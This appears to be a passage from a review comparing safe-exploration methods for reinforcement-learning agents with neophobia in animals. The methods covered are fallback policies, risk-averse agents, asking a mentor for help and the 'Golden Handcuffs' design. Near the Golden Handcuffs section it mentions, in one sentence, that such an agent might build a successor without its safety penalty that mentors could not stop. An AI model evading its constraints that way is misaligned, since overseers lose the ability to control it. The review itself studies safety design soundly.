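Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious fallback policy as well as a cost signal. They first train the fallback in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback, and an allowance for uncertainty. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback takes over.

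Suppose the limit on total harm is 10, the harm so far is 4, the action's predicted harm is 3 and the allowance for uncertainty is 4. The total is 11, so the agent uses the fallback. If later data reduce the allowance to 1, the total is 8 and the agent may try the action.

The agent also earns an exploration bonus for the same uncertainty when it plans in its learned model of the world. Uncertainty therefore attracts the agent in this calculation but can stop it in another, much as Montgomery supposed that novelty arouses both curiosity and fear. The simulated runs end wherever the fallback would take over, which rewards the agent for plans that do not need the fallback. In two tasks, the agent relied on the fallback less as training went on.

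Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the agent very probably stays within its limit in every training episode. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Over five training runs, the car kept its measured cost within the limit and by the end was earning about twice the fallback's reward.

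In a simulated task where a cart had to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted range, average regret was lowest when the exploration bonus was of intermediate size. With too small a bonus, the agent did not discover enough safe options, and with too large a one, it spent too long gathering information instead of reward. The loss from over-exploring shrank as training went on, because the agent had longer to use what it had learned. Performance therefore followed an inverted U as curiosity grew stronger, whereas Wundt's curve relates pleasure to the strength of a stimulus.

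The proof assumes that the fallback is safe enough wherever it takes over, which is hard to know in advance. The limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, so collisions can still happen. The agent also starts afresh after each episode.

### Too cautious to find the safe path

Caution can stop an agent from finding the safest option. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) show this with a maze that has two paths to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The long path always costs 4, while the short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there. With a 15 percent chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is under the limit, so an agent that considers only averages takes it. An agent that uses CVaR to judge each path by its worst 5 percent of cases should take the long path.

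The risk-averse agent often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the error, which resembles the self-censoring of timid mice in Shen and Dayan's model. They address this by making the agent optimistic while it explores, so that it favours actions whose reward could plausibly be high and whose cost could plausibly be low. The table shows the results of ten runs for each method, with failures counted as 500,000 steps.

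| Chance of a guard | Method | Runs that found the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Risk-averse | 6 | 308,000 |
| 15% | Risk-averse, exploring optimistically | 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% | Risk-averse | 3 | 425,000 |
| 10% | Risk-averse, exploring optimistically | 8 | 263,000 |

The gains were smaller in other tests. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, average reward rose from 33.8 to 34.2 at one level of risk aversion, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building with occasional power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfortable range 65 percent of the time during cuts with the optimistic agent, compared with 70 percent with the other risk-averse agent.

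Wendl and colleagues' agent is pessimistic about cost during training, while McCarthy and colleagues' is optimistic about it. Optimism makes sense in a simulator, where mistakes do no real harm. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims instead to produce an agent that is safe by the end of training.

### Caution without a labelled danger

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an agent could become cautious about unfamiliar things that nobody had marked as dangerous. They trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The agent earned 1 point for naming the right digit, nothing for naming a wrong one, and 0.25 points, whatever the image, for an eleventh action, which they describe as asking for help. After training the agent on digits, they showed it pictures of clothes.

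A boot is not a digit, so the sensible choice is the guaranteed 0.25. An ordinary learner chose it less than 2 percent of the time because it treated the boot as the digit it most resembled. To address this, the researchers trained many neural networks on the same digits from different random starting points. The networks' predictions match for digits but may differ for a boot, which one network may treat as a 2 and another as a 7. An agent that prepares for the worst of these predictions has reason to prefer the action for which they all match.

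The most cautious version of the agent asked for help with 29 percent of the clothing images when it needed one strategy for all of them, and with 89 percent when it chose separately for each image. In the second case it asked for help with only 2 percent of new digits, so it was not cautious about every new image. It sometimes failed to ask when a letter looked like a digit, such as "o" or "s". Asking for help with unfamiliar images is closer to neophobia than a cost limit is, but the agent had an action known to be safe, and it never learned whether the new images were harmless.

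An agent can also ask a person for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it has already learned about. The agent needs a good measure of similarity and a mentor worth following, but no list of dangers. Plaut and colleagues proved that such an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

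The proof gives only a weak guarantee for complicated situations. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on total regret after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). When *n* is 10, the power is 21/22, so the bound grows almost in proportion to *T*.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution towards novelty into the agent's beliefs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive −*L*, a very large penalty that never actually occurs. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it sees little to gain from a new plan and a risk of losing a great deal.

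Suppose that staying with a familiar plan yields 0.9, and that a new plan yields 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails.

| Imagined result of failure | Value of the new plan | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | New plan |
| −9 | 0.90 | Neither |
| −100 | −0.01 | Familiar plan |

With a penalty of −100, the new plan is the better choice only if its chance of failure is below about 1 in 1,000. This resembles the life-history explanation of shyness.

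The agent expects danger from new events because it gives some weight to every world that a computer program could describe. These include worlds that match all its experience so far but yield −*L* forever once a particular event first happens. Each extra bit in the event's description roughly halves the weight of such a world, so the agent expects the most danger from new events with short descriptions. This matters because every moment is new in some detail, and an agent that expected equal danger from all novelty could do nothing.

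A mentor takes over if the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less. With a penalty of −100 and a reward of at most 1, this happens when even the best plan carries about a 2 percent chance of permanent disaster. In the example above, the agent can keep to its familiar plan. Mentors also take over at random to explore, because the agent does not start exploring by itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem shows that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. Their safety theorem implies that, if *L* is large enough, the agent's own planning will never cause any given simple event unless a mentor has already caused it. So if no mentor would ever cause a certain catastrophe, and a short enough program could recognise it, the agent will not cause it either.

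This safety requires a penalty, *L*, of at least 2^*n*, where *n* is the event's description length in bits plus a constant. If *n* is 100, *L* must exceed 10^30. The capability bound contains factors of about *L* squared, so with such a large penalty it would guarantee nothing in any realistic time, although the agent might do better than the bound.

The mentors also have to choose many of the agent's actions for a long time. Under the schedule in the capability theorem, if the agent values a reward one step later at 99 percent of an immediate one, mentors still choose about 70 percent of the actions around step one million. Their share falls to about 4 percent only around step 10^12.

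An agent stuck in a trap would count as a success under that theorem, as it would under asymptotic optimality. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by starting the agent and mentor from the same state. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, avoiding traps depends on the safety theorem and on mentors that know how to avoid them.

Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly and that they have not tested an approximation. They note that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never surpass its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an earlier design that also used a mentor but became cautious by considering the worst of several models of the world. The newer design is simpler and has a limit on how slowly it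 learns.

### Compared with a neophobic animal

The table compares these methods with neophobia on three points.

| Source of caution | Someone must label the danger | Effect of harmless experience | Smallest step towards something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neophobia | No | Usually fades | A look, a sniff or a nibble |
| Cost limit alone | Yes | Estimated cost may fall | None built in |
| Safe set | Yes | Safe area grows | The nearest place that counts as safe |
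| Fallback | Yes, but uncertainty alone can trigger it | Fallback takes over less often | One action, then the fallback |
| Asking for help | No | Fewer requests | None; the agent acts or asks |
| Golden Handcuffs | No | Protection lapses after enough repetitions | None; the agent or a mentor acts |

A formula in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof shows when the protection ends. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, the agent's own planning cannot cause any of the event's first 36 occurrences. Once mentors have caused it 36 times, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it too. Mentors therefore provide evidence that a timid agent would never collect itself, as a rat does for other rats when it comes home with a new food on its breath.

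Agents that use the methods that need no label can't test something new in a small way, as a rat does when it nibbles unfamiliar food. They either act fully or leave the decision to someone else. The rover at the edge of its safe area behaves more like the rat, but only because it can measure the danger.

An animal's initial caution may come from its ancestors, its own experience or its companions, and researchers have imitated more than one of these sources. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) describes an agent that learns across many tasks to suppress random actions near hazards, somewhat as evolution might shape an instinct. However, the hazards are the same in every task, and each carries a negative reward.

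In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) had a "parent" show an agent a few image sequences that ended in death. The agent gives itself a negative reward when what it has just seen resembles those sequences, so it can learn to avoid death without dying first. Unlike neophobia, this is a fear of things that resemble a known danger.

Sanchez and colleagues changed the threshold for this fear response and produced a range of behaviour that they compare with anxiety disorders. Designers can similarly make Golden Handcuffs agents more or less cautious by changing *L*. They know where the caution comes from, unlike a biologist watching a timid mouse. But variation set by hand doesn't explain why both bold and shy animals persist in nature.

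Machines and animals both lose opportunities through caution. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "exploration paralysis", in which an agent keeps replanning within familiar territory even though its goal lies outside. Staying put is sensible if the unknown area may be dangerous, but it is a fault if the agent merely overvalues what it knows.

### How much caution machines have in 2026

Some artificial exploration methods now include caution. Wendl and colleagues' car learned on real hardware while keeping its measured cost within a limit, and several methods come with proofs that they are safe during training. The standard exploration bonuses still lack caution, so designers have to add it separately.

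Caution towards novelty itself is much less developed. The methods with the best results on robots or terrain data depend on a cost signal or a safety measurement. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent needed neither to handle images of clothing, but its task was simple, and Golden Handcuffs is only a mathematical proposal. Wendl and colleagues' agent comes closest to combining caution towards novelty with a cost signal, because its uncertainty about something new counts towards its cost limit before any harm has occurred.

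Language-model agents can learn another kind of caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training them on written traits, such as treating each additional unit of money or computing power as worth much less than the last. This makes an agent more careful when it gambles with resources, but does not necessarily make it wary of unfamiliar situations.

A version of the standard neophobia test could measure the remaining gap between artificial agents and neophobic animals. Researchers could put several new objects, one of them harmful, beside a familiar source of reward, and give the agent no cost signal until it touched the harmful one. A neophobic animal should hesitate near all the new objects at first and later relax around the harmless ones, whereas an agent with only a cost limit should go straight to the reward on its first visit.
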